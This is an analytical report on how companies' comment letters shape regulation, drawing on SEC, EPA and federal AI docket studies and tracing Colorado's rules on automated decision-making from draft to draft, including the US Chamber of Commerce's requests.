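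Listed companies sent only 327 of the letters, and 96% of those favoured management, for example by asking for less oversight of executives. The SEC cited 61% of the companies' letters but only 7% of those from individuals. After subtracting changes that went against each letter, a company's letter had on average 0.35 more changes in its favour than an academic's. This difference is substantial because the average rule had only about two material changes.

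The advantage remained when the researchers accounted for a letter's length and sophistication. They conclude that the SEC probably also considers who is writing, partly because large companies can afford to sue. Carpenter and colleagues instead attribute much of wealthy companies' success to expertise. The two teams studied different rules and measured sophistication differently, one by counting technical terms and the other by asking GPT-4 to score each letter.

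Threats of lawsuits seldom appear in comment letters. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin coded 300 comments on 30 financial rules and found that 80% contained only information. However, every commenter that later went to court had made a legal threat in its comment. Richer organisations were no more likely to make threats than poorer ones. A large company may not need to mention a lawsuit if officials already know it can pay for one.

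Du and colleagues also found that when the SEC cited a company's letter in connection with a change that favoured management, the company's shares fell by about 0.7% relative to the market in the three days around the final rule. Shares in companies whose letters had no such success rose by about 0.7%. The researchers conclude that managers had lobbied for their own interests at shareholders' expense. A company's letter may therefore not represent everyone with a stake in the company.

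They also use the share prices to answer the objection that the SEC proposes harsh rules and softens them later regardless of the letters. They argue that if investors had expected the softening, prices would not have moved when the final rule came out. But the price movements show that the final rules contained news for investors, who may not have known what the SEC was planning. The SEC could still have decided on the changes before it read any letters.

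A larger study found that most of the companies' advantage was present before the comment period. Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker describe it in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The SEC asks the public specific questions in its drafts, so the researchers could match each answer to its question, which gave them about 395,000 separate positions.

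Companies agreed with the draft text 64% of the time, and ordinary investors 39%. After accounting for differences between questions, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with the draft. For provisions that the SEC adopted, the gap was only 1.2 points. Where the SEC dropped a provision, the outcome matched ordinary investors' views more often than companies'. This is in tension with Acs and Coglianese's evidence that business lobbying blocks rules, though they studied whole rules at many agencies, while Downing and colleagues studied individual provisions at the SEC.

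Downing and colleagues measured agreement, not causation, but the timing fits the earlier evidence on contacts between companies and officials before a draft appears. They also found that the SEC cited academics, lawyers and other experts far more often than their views prevailed. Counting every citation as a success would therefore exaggerate experts' influence.

### Letters that agencies cite but do not follow

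Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, covering many agencies, distinguished between agencies acknowledging a comment and being influenced by it. Tran and colleagues report its main result, that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change in response. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially ones from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to officials wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping control over the policy.

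This result is strong evidence against using citations alone to measure influence. Some letters support the draft, and their senders get what they want when the rule stays unchanged, so the result doesn't mean that agencies refused two-thirds of what the letters asked for. The other third of citations cannot all count as influence, since officials may have had additional reasons for changing the text.

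*DOCKET* (2026), a paper on using AI to prepare comments on rules, includes a similar check on 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision of a final rule. A language model judged that the agency had adopted specific wording from the comment in 13.8% of the pairs, met the concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the remaining pairs, the comment and provision shared a topic, but the model found no sign of influence.

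All of these provisions were new or had changed since the draft, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for comments in general. Wording from comments appeared in 26% of the pairs involving a new provision, compared with 10.8% of those involving a modified one. A commenter's text may save officials the most work when they are adding a new section.

### Following individual obligations

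A rule can contain hundreds of separate obligations, and a company may care about only one of them. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, therefore compared draft and final rules one obligation at a time in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Leahey used software to extract sentences stating what someone must, must not or may do. Across 954 pairs of draft and final rules from 2016 to 2026, only 32% of the proposed obligations reappeared in recognisable form.

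About 13,700 obligations in the drafts disappeared from the final rules, and about 2,050 survived in modified form. Another 6,700 or so obligations in the final rules had no counterpart in the drafts. Of the obligations that survived, fewer than 1% changed in force, for example from "must" to "may". Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than line-by-line editing. If so, a company should spend more effort on getting a requirement deleted than on getting it softened.

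Leahey warns, however, that rewording can look like removal because the software compares sentence structure, not meaning. If an agency splits one long requirement into three short ones, the program may record one removal and three additions, even though companies must do exactly what the draft would have required. About 57% of proposed obligations survived at the Treasury and 19% at the Department of the Interior, but this difference could reflect drafting habits as much as outside pressure. Leahey did not compare the changes with the comments, so the 32% figure cannot show how many obligations disappeared because someone objected.

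In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a language model to match 70,075 comments with individual obligations in a sample of EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. This gap is weak evidence of influence because it came mostly from differences between rulemakings. Within a single rulemaking, the link between comments and revisions was weaker and could have been due to chance.

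Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. The EPA was also about as likely to revise obligations that commenters supported as ones they opposed. Both results make it unlikely that comments drive most changes, though a few letters could still have affected a few important clauses.

The study probably missed some of the letters that mattered most. More than half of the EPA comments in the wider collection consisted only of an attachment, a format that organisations often use for detailed submissions. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, only a sample. Some obligations that seemed to have drawn no comments may have been discussed for several pages in an attachment they did not read.

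They also found that a program that compares wording often could not tell an editorial change from a substantive one. Replacing "30 days" with "90 days" alters very little text but may save a company a great deal of money. A rule can also be completely rewritten without changing what anyone has to do. Leahey describes the same problem, which affects any study that relies on text similarity.

### Drafts written with the letters in mind

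Even a perfect comparison of the draft and final rules could overstate the influence of companies' comments if officials propose stricter rules than they want, as the EPA may have done with its air-pollution rules. For example, officials who want companies to report incidents within 30 days can propose 10 days and then agree to 30. A researcher would then wrongly attribute the 20 extra days to the companies' letters.

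Researchers can also underestimate companies' influence. Officials at another agency might prefer a 10-day deadline but propose 30 days because they fear companies will sue. The companies write in support, and the text stays the same. The researcher finds no influence, although fear of a lawsuit had already moved the deadline by 20 days.

The title of a 2020 article by the political scientist Brian Libgober, *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking*, sums up this problem. A proposal is strategic when officials write it with the likely reaction in mind. Comments are endogenous when they depend on the proposal, as when companies read it before deciding whether to write. A company that is happy with the draft has little reason to comment, so the letters come disproportionately from organisations that want something changed.

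Organisations may also write more when they expect to succeed. *Policy Influence* suggests that this makes it harder to estimate whether public campaigns work. Badly drafted rules create a similar difficulty, as in the air-pollution study. *SEC Rulemaking* reports that rules attracting longer comments and more disagreement were less likely to survive, but flaws in the rules could explain both the comments and the failures.

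Researchers can also look for the influence of lobbying in share prices. Before an agency announces a final rule, a bank's share price should already reflect what investors expect the rule to contain, including any concessions they foresee, so a sudden movement after the announcement reflects something they did not expect. In *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) used price changes in the hours after announcements to estimate what companies gain from lobbying. If shares in companies that lobbied outperform shares in similar companies that did not, the rule may contain something the lobbying companies asked for.

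In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter (2018) applied this approach to the Federal Reserve's Dodd-Frank rules. According to Libgober and Rashin, companies can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professionally written comments. Even a small rise in a large bank's share price could be worth more than that.

This method uses share prices rather than matching wording, so it can detect the value of a deletion or an exemption. But the banks that comment often have the most at stake, so an unexpectedly lenient rule would help them more than other banks even if the Federal Reserve had ignored every letter. Share prices also don't measure a rule's value to the public or to companies without listed shares, including many start-ups.

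None of these researchers could randomly assign letters to agencies, as drugs are assigned to patients in a medical trial. They can make comparisons fairer by looking at organisations of the same type or provisions within the same rule, but they still cannot observe the rule that officials would have written without the letters.

### What the studies support together

The studies provide strong evidence that comment letters sometimes affect final rules. Some of the best evidence comes from individual cases. For example, the SEC adopted edits from the Chamber of Commerce's marked-up draft, and officials are unlikely to have arrived at the same specific edits by chance. The broader figures are less certain, but agencies appear to grant a sizeable minority of the substantive requests they receive.

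Businesses usually have more success changing final rules than individuals and mass campaigns do. It is much less clear whether they have more success than well-prepared advocacy groups, partly because such groups appear in so few dockets. Expertise plausibly explains much of the business advantage, but access to agencies before the draft and the ability to sue may be just as important. Estimates of how much businesses change rules depend so much on the method and the agency that a single percentage would be misleading.

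Most of this research concerns the EPA and the financial regulators, and agencies differ widely. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) studied 125 rules from the EPA, the workplace-safety regulator OSHA and the communications regulator FCC. All three consulted outsiders extensively, but their methods differed so much that the paper warns against generalising from any one of them. State agencies writing AI rules differ even more from the agencies in these samples. When a company's request appears in such a rule, a reader needs to check what the other letters asked for, what reasons the agency gave and whether the idea predated the company's letter.

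## What companies' letters on AI ask for and what evidence they cite

Federal agencies have invited thousands of comments on AI but issued few binding rules, so researchers can seldom compare a draft AI rule with a final one. Instead, they have studied the letters themselves. In a study published in November 2026, Tran and colleagues recorded the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 federal AI dockets. Two other teams sorted the responses the White House received in 2025 before writing its AI Action Plan.

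### Counting citations

If companies use comment letters to control what officials know, their letters should contain more technical evidence than other people's. Tran and colleagues tested this by counting citations in comments from 40 dockets, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They used a language model to find sentences that cited a source, and checked its results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did cite a source.

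The comments contained about 26,500 citations. More than half were to websites, a broad category that includes news stories and company blog posts. Research articles and government documents each made up about a fifth, and legal sources about 6%.

Longer comments cite more sources, so a simple count would partly measure length. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that compares comments of equal length and allows for differences between dockets and between organisations. In simplified form, their result is:

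expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)<sup>1.26</sup>

A business comment of typical length cites an estimated 4.01 sources. The group ratio is the number of sources another kind of commenter cites divided by the number a business cites.

| Commenter | Group ratio | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
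| Trade groups | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Citations also increase with length. A comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many, so a company could match a university's count by writing twice as much.

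The groups also cited different kinds of sources. In letters of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade groups cited about the same number of research articles as businesses but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations supplying the legal argument. If so, a company's own letter shows only part of the evidence its industry presents.

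### Preprints and self-citation

A preprint is a research paper released before other experts have reviewed it for a journal or conference. Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. Of the 921 preprints that commenters cited, 43.5% later passed peer review, and some of the others may have been too recent to have done so. Civil society organisations had the highest share of preprints (51%) and trade groups the lowest (26%), but these gaps could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for comment length and differences between individual organisations.

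Preprints are normal in AI research, and a rule based only on peer-reviewed papers might describe systems that are no longer in use. But officials who rely on a preprint have to judge its quality themselves, and agencies without AI specialists may find that hard.

The researchers did not find that businesses commenting on AI cited their own work more than other commenters did. They had expected this because a study of food companies' submissions on public health had found it. About 56% of the commenters they examined cited themselves at least once, and 38 commenters accounted for more than half of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade groups.

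Of the research articles that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures, from Tran and colleagues, contradict their discussion section, where they write that businesses refer most often to their own research. When businesses did cite research by their own staff, 64% of the articles were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. There were only 117 such business citations, and the researchers present this difference as a subject for further study.

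The measure also misses some research that companies paid for. It counts a cited article as a self-citation only if an author belongs to the organisation that sent the comment. If a company funds a university team and then cites the team's paper, the paper looks independent.

### Whether comments are a means of information capture

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their data count against a simple version of that idea, in which companies overwhelm officials with more references than anyone else can supply. Civil society organisations cited more research articles than businesses did, even without the adjustment for length.

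The data are much weaker evidence against information capture as Wendy Wagner describes it, which depends on the volume and technical complexity of what companies send. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which removed most of the effect of volume. They also left out extra attachments, including the reports and studies that some commenters appended. Only 165 submissions had such attachments and many were duplicates, so the effect on the averages is probably small. But long technical appendices are the kind of material that worries Wagner.

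The number of citations in a letter is also a poor measure of its technical complexity. An AI developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for them. Few citations could therefore mean either that a company has weak evidence or that it has evidence nobody else can check.

Wagner's argument also depends on agencies' duty to respond to comments. Some of these dockets are requests for information, where agencies have no such duty, so companies may save their largest submissions for binding rules.

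Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures the evidence commenters supplied, not its effect on officials. The financial regulators studied by Carpenter and colleagues seemed to favour letters with legal citations. If officials writing AI rules do too, the trade groups' legal sources may matter more than the companies' short reference lists.

The researchers also describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. Their evidence for these labels is weak because they did not record which policies each comment supported. A campaign group could, for example, cite 40 sources that all favour the same ban.

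### What companies wanted in the AI Action Plan

The largest collection of AI comments came in response to a request about the federal AI Action Plan. On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to write the plan within 180 days, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took comments from February 6 to March 15. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the request, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates. According to the request, the plan should sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The president had already chosen those aims, but commenters could influence how the government pursued them.

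Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort all the responses by sender and outlook. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what they called civil society. The last label is misleading, because the group includes private individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as the bank JPMorgan Chase. Two language models tested on the task agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85% of the time. The most useful part of the study is therefore the researchers' own close reading of 45 letters.

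Most of the technology companies in that sample wanted light regulation and a single federal policy instead of differing state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the federal government to override state AI laws, as did several venture capital firms. One of those firms, True Ventures, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". In these assessments, a company examines the likely effects of its software. Several companies also wanted standards to stay voluntary.

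The companies disagreed on other subjects, often in line with what they sell. Meta, which releases models that anyone can download, opposed export controls on such models, while Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, wanted controls on some of them. Intel asked for security features built into computer chips. Amazon promoted its own cloud service for top-secret government work. Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems".

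Companies and civil rights groups disagreed about audits. IBM wanted companies to assess high-risk systems voluntarily and opposed mandatory outside audits, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits. The choice between these approaches would also determine how much work audit firms get.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared 755 comments from organisations with the finished plan, an advisory document that the White House published on July 23, 2025. The IAPP found broad support among organisations for AI education, new energy supplies for data centres and the work of NIST, all of which the plan included. Many organisations also asked for a national privacy law and safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, which the plan left out. It also left out copyright, although nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented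 were worried that developers were training models on protected work.

### Requests that match the plan

Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* compares seven AI companies' requests with the plan and concludes that the companies won several provisions. The comparison below combines that paper with the IAPP's analysis and the letters that Carvão and colleagues read.

| Request | Some of those who made it | What the plan contained |
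|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental permits for data centres | Meta, OpenAI, Amazon | New exemptions from environmental review, and work towards a nationwide permit |
| A federal override of state AI laws | Google, Meta, OpenAI | An instruction to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | A "supportive environment" for them |
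| Looser export controls | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Stronger enforcement |
| Protection for creators whose work trains AI | Most individual commenters | Nothing on copyright |

The permits are the best evidence that the letters influenced the plan. Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, and the plan took up that specific idea. Dinesh argues that officials must have taken such details from the letters. They may have, but faster permits were also an obvious goal for an administration that wanted more data centres, and six of the seven companies asked for them. To credit Meta's letter, a researcher would need evidence, such as an internal draft, that officials had not considered the permit before reading it.

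Dinesh also argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies when an agency makes a rule, and the Action Plan was not a rule.

The paper's argument about open models is even weaker. It infers that Meta probably had a strong influence because no other leading AI company discussed the subject. But Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI's letter arguing that the country needs both open and closed models, and they describe IBM as making a particularly strong case for openness. When several companies ask for the same thing, a match cannot show which letter had influence, or whether any did.

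The administration had also stated many of its views before it read the comments. In February 2025, a month before the comment period closed, Vice President Vance warned at a summit in Paris that overregulation could stop a new industrial revolution. Companies knew what the White House wanted to hear and could tailor their letters to it. Such letters would closely match the plan without having changed it.

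Gaps between the letters and the plan are just as hard to interpret. The plan left out copyright, so AI developers remained free to argue in court that the law already allows them to train on protected work. That would have satisfied a company that wanted no new restrictions, even though the omission might look like a defeat for everyone who raised the issue.

Later events also suggest caution about treating companies' letters as the main cause of the lenient policy of 2025. By June 2026 the administration was proposing to vet AI models, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry reeling after betting heavily on Trump. If the letters had been the main cause, we might expect the same companies to have prevented this change. The White House may instead have agreed with them for a time.

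### The request about rules that hinder AI

The Action Plan directed OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal rules were hindering AI. OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared on September 26, and the comment period closed a month later. OSTP asked people to name specific rules, with legal citations where possible, and to suggest waivers, exemptions or changes. It said that it would not reply to individual submissions and that the responses would not commit it to anything.

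All six questions were about barriers to AI and how to remove them, which favoured companies that wanted fewer rules. None covered which rules work well or where new ones are needed. OSTP did state that complete deregulation would not bring the benefits of AI, and critics could still write in. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, used its letter to defend civil rights law and ask for mandatory independent audits of high-risk systems, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape*.

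These requests can be specific. In a letter signed by Richards (2025), the US Chamber of Commerce proposed an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use complex models under their own internal controls. American law requires lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit, which is difficult when such a model makes the decision. The Chamber also complained that companies often need a full new security certification when they add AI features to software the government has already approved. Officials may not know about these practical problems until someone who deals with them writes in.

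In the same letter, the Chamber also asked, much more broadly, that people who bring discrimination claims over AI models have to prove intent, not just unequal results. If lawmakers agreed, a bias audit that found unequal results would no longer show that a company had broken the law, and companies would have less reason to buy one.

The Chamber offered uneven evidence. It cited its own report on small businesses and a study estimating that Colorado's first AI law could eliminate up to 40,000 jobs. Its complaints about particular rules often included exact legal references, so officials can check them more easily than a forecast of job losses.

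OSTP had asked about federal rules, but one of the industry groups' main requests was to override state laws. TechNet's *Comment on OSTP AI Regulatory Reform* (2025), from a technology trade group, asked for this along with safe harbours and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. On December 11, about six weeks after comments closed, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Representative Zoe Lofgren said at a hearing that the order told the Justice Department to sue states over such laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them, according to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026).

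Despite their timing, the letters at most gave the White House more arguments for a policy it had already chosen. The Action Plan had threatened states' funding in July, and Axios noted that the administration's preference for a federal standard was known before the comments arrived.

There is less sign of change in the federal rules that OSTP had asked about. In written testimony from January 2026, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, OSTP director Kratsios (2026) mentioned the request as evidence of progress. He said the office was working with industry and the public to relieve innovators of undue burdens, but did not name any rule that the government had changed as a result. Agencies may have used the comments since then without saying so.

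### Channels outside the docket

Comment letters are only one way for companies to influence AI policy, and experts may not consider them the most important. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry could capture American AI regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials think about), thirteen advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine control over what information reaches officials. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the industry's prestige. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

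These interviews record what a small group of experts believed in 2024. They cannot show how often each channel works, and even a channel that several experts mentioned might have little effect. But they suggest why a company might have great influence even if its letters cite few sources. If officials already see AI policy as a race with China, the company does not need to cite many sources to argue for speed.

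Later evidence supports parts of this account. Dinesh reports that since 2020 Meta has spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying and Amazon $84.5 million, compared with $2.6 million for OpenAI and $1.4 million for Anthropic. But these totals cover lobbying on every subject. In 2024, eight AI companies lobbied on 401 bills, only 84 of which mentioned AI or a related term in their titles. Tran and colleagues cite research from 2024 to 2026 on lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and conclude that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in all three.

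Some AI policy is now being developed without a docket. In August 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a new federal process that could affect how companies develop advanced AI, although many of its details were confidential. A month later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still secret in early October, when Democrats pressed for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

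While the framework's text stays secret, nobody outside the process can check whether it contains what a particular company asked for, or write to object to a clause. The secrecy does not prove that companies control the framework. Officials also disagree among themselves, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a new White House task force that had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

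## Two state AI rules followed from draft to draft

Colorado and California have written detailed rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software that scores, ranks or classifies people for decisions about hiring, lending or rental housing. Each state published more than one draft, so anyone can compare individual clauses across versions, which is seldom possible with federal AI policy. The Colorado record is more detailed because the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to the state's attorney general in July, September and October 2026, and commented on the rules clause by clause in its last two letters.

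### What Colorado's elected officials had already decided

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Critics called it complex and burdensome for business. After attempts to amend it failed in 2025, legislators postponed it and Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to design a replacement, according to DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It dropped the old law's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) explains. These concessions were probably bigger than any in the rules that followed, and elected officials made them before the attorney general's office had published any of those rules.

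The new law gives people rights mainly after a bad outcome, such as a rejected job application. The organisation that used the software must explain the decision, help the person see and correct the data behind it, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. These duties apply only if the software "materially influenced" the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law has no minimum company size and covers non-profits, so who must comply depends largely on what that phrase means.

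The attorney general's office, formally the Colorado Department of Law, had promised to revise its August draft by September 23. The revised text, called the interim draft, came out on October 6, less than three weeks before the hearing. The table compares the two drafts on five points. Its last column is based on the October letter that Crenshaw signed for the Chamber, so it reflects a critic's reading of the interim draft.

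| Clause | August draft | Chamber's September request | Interim draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Materially influence" | Two alternative tests | The narrower test | The narrower test, with a presumption of influence |
| Sources of data | Name every source | Give only categories of source | Name every source |
| Scores | Disclose them to the person | Give no right to correct them | Disclose them, with no right to correct them |
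| Human review | Independent reviewer, no help from ADMT, detailed records | Any trained reviewer with power to override, free to use software | Still more detailed than the Chamber wanted |
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | A grace period or lenient early enforcement | January 1, 2027, with a promise of lenient enforcement |

### Which software counts

Under the statute, software materially influences a decision if its output is more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and affects the outcome. In July, before the August draft existed, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked for a tighter threshold and pointed to California, whose rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also complained that month that Colorado's definitions were broader than California's.

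The office responded by offering the public a choice of two tests in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). It said it had based them on the statute's wording, on how Colorado law interprets "de minimis" and on the comments it had received. Under the broader test, an output is negligible only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it doesn't become negligible just because something else mattered more. Under the narrower test, an output is negligible unless it was a substantial factor, and a company can point to other information that played a significantly larger role.

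Suppose an employer's software gives an applicant 41 out of 100. A recruiter sees the score, reads the application carefully and rejects the applicant, mainly for lack of experience but partly because of the score. Under the broader test, the software has influenced the decision, and the applicant can demand an explanation. Under the narrower test, the employer can argue that the recruiter's own reading mattered far more than the score. If the argument succeeds, the employer doesn't have to explain the score or offer a review.

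In a September letter to the attorney general, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked for the narrower test, and the interim draft adopted it. In October the Chamber praised the interim draft for letting companies rebut a claim of influence by showing that they had applied a fixed cut-off consistently or had reviewed substantial information independently. Both defences were already in the August notice. The cut-off defence, with a minimum grade average as its example, was part of the broader test, and independent review was part of the narrower one. The office seems to have combined them, which benefited companies. The September letter may have decided the choice between the tests, but the office had written the main ideas of both before receiving it.

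Some of the wording more likely came from California. Its final rules exclude a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision on that basis. Colorado's narrower test uses similar words to cover the decision-maker's understanding of the subject, analysis of other information, and authority to make or change the decision. Colorado officials may have taken this from California because the July letters referred them to it, or because they read California's rules on their own.

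The narrower test lowers companies' costs and removes protection from people like the applicant in the example. It is harder to call it the correction of an error, because the legislature wrote "non-de minimis", and many factors are more than trifling but less than substantial. The 2024 law used the phrase "substantial factor" and set a fairly low bar for it. The governor's working group replaced it with "materially influence", which Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace* describes as a higher bar. The rules have now brought back the old phrase with a stricter meaning. Defenders of the narrower test can reply that the statute also requires an effect on the outcome, which a minor factor may not have. Still, the Chamber supported the reading that fits the statute's words less well, although it elsewhere accused the office of going beyond the statute.

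The Chamber did not get everything it wanted on this clause, because the interim draft kept a presumption from both August tests. The office presumes that the software influenced a decision if the output concerns the person, the decision was consistent with the output, and the decision-maker saw the output or the software used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. The company must then show otherwise. The Chamber objects that agreement does not prove causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion as accurate software without relying on it.

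That is true, but a presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the employer, unlike the applicant, has records of what the recruiter read and when. If the office struck the condition about agreement and did nothing else, the presumption would oddly extend to decisions that went against the software, because all three conditions must be met. The Chamber avoids this by asking the office to rewrite the clause around the human reviewer's role, but people seeking an explanation would then lose most of the help the presumption gives them.

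### Naming the sources of data

A company must disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data its software used. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the company to name every source, including data brokers, courts, schools and social media companies. If a broker had collected the data from someone else, the company had to name both.

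In September the Chamber asked for categories such as "public records" instead. It argued that names would expose commercial relationships and create security risks, and that many companies don't know where their suppliers get data. The interim draft did not make this change. It also appears to be stricter, because in its October letter the Chamber objected to a presumption that a company knows its vendors' sources, and the August text had no such presumption.

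The Chamber's textual argument is weak. The Chamber says that listing categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source, but the categories in the statute most naturally describe the data. A person might need both the category of data and the name of the source, because the name of a county court doesn't show whether the software used an eviction record or a criminal conviction.

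The practical argument is stronger. A small landlord who buys a tenant score may be unable to make the seller reveal its suppliers. The August draft limited the required contents of the first notice to information a company receives from the software's developer, but it did not repeat that limit in the clause on naming sources. In October the Chamber proposed, as a fallback, requiring companies to name only the direct supplier of the data. This would lower costs and still give a person somewhere to start. Disclosing only the categories of sources would withhold much more information. Someone refused a flat because of another person's eviction record needs to know which broker holds that record, and a category such as "public records" would not identify the broker.

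### Seeing a score and correcting it

In the August draft, a company that rejected someone because of a score had to reveal the score. One of the office's examples was a tenant who had to pay a double deposit after software rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. People could also ask for every score, ranking or prediction that the software had produced about them.

In September the Chamber objected to putting scores in the first notice. On later requests for data, it asked mainly for confirmation that seeing a score gives no right to have it corrected, and the interim draft included it. No one lost anything by the change, since the statute already excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. Shapiro found that agencies grant clarifications of this sort more readily than changes of substance.

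In October the Chamber went further and asked that companies disclose only the categories of data behind a score, not the score. It argued that competitors or fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates. A single score reveals little, but someone who collected many scores and the data behind them could learn more. California, whose definitions the Chamber prefers, gives people the specific output that software produced about them. A tenant who never sees the score of 82 may struggle to argue that it was wrong, even with accurate data.

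The interim draft also added a requirement that, if third parties hold the relevant data, the company must give the person a list of those parties within 15 days. The August draft had required companies to correct data in their own systems, which would not help if the mistake was in a vendor's data. The office may have been trying to close this gap, since its August notice had asked whether vendors should have to help with such requests. The Chamber wants companies to name only their direct supplier and to have 45 days. The extra month would do people little harm in most cases, but it is a long wait for someone trying to rent a particular flat.

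### Human review

The August draft was most detailed on human review. "Whenever feasible", the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. The company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation and record what evidence the reviewer considered. ADMT could not assist in the review. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a piece for employers by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, says the draft went "well beyond the statute" on points such as who may conduct a review.

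The Chamber asked the office to limit this to the statute's standard, which it summarised as a trained person with authority to override the decision. It argued that small businesses would struggle to find an independent reviewer, but did not mention the draft's qualifier, "whenever feasible". The August draft also listed a company's size and capacity among the factors that determine whether a review is commercially reasonable at all. The objection applies better to the protection against retaliation, which had no such exception.

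Its objection to the ban on software is more persuasive. Read literally, the ban might stop a reviewer from using a second ADMT system to check the first for mistakes. But if reviewers could use any tool, a company could use the original software to generate a justification for its own output, and the reviewer might simply accept it. A ban limited to the software under review would address that risk while still letting reviewers use other tools.

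The Chamber also objected to a sentence saying that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", because it seemed to imply that a reviewer who upheld a decision had not reviewed it properly. But in one of the August draft's examples, a reviewer checks the software behind a shop's credit card, finds that it worked as intended and properly confirms the refusal. Stating explicitly that a meaningful review can uphold a decision would still remove the ambiguity without weakening anyone's rights.

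The commenters disagreed most clearly about records. The Chamber wanted fewer because they could become evidence in lawsuits. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers actually considered, along with reasons specific to each decision. A record that helps a person show that nobody read their appeal is, for the company, the litigation risk the Chamber described. Not keeping such records would save some money on paperwork, but much of the saving would come from making the right to review harder to enforce.

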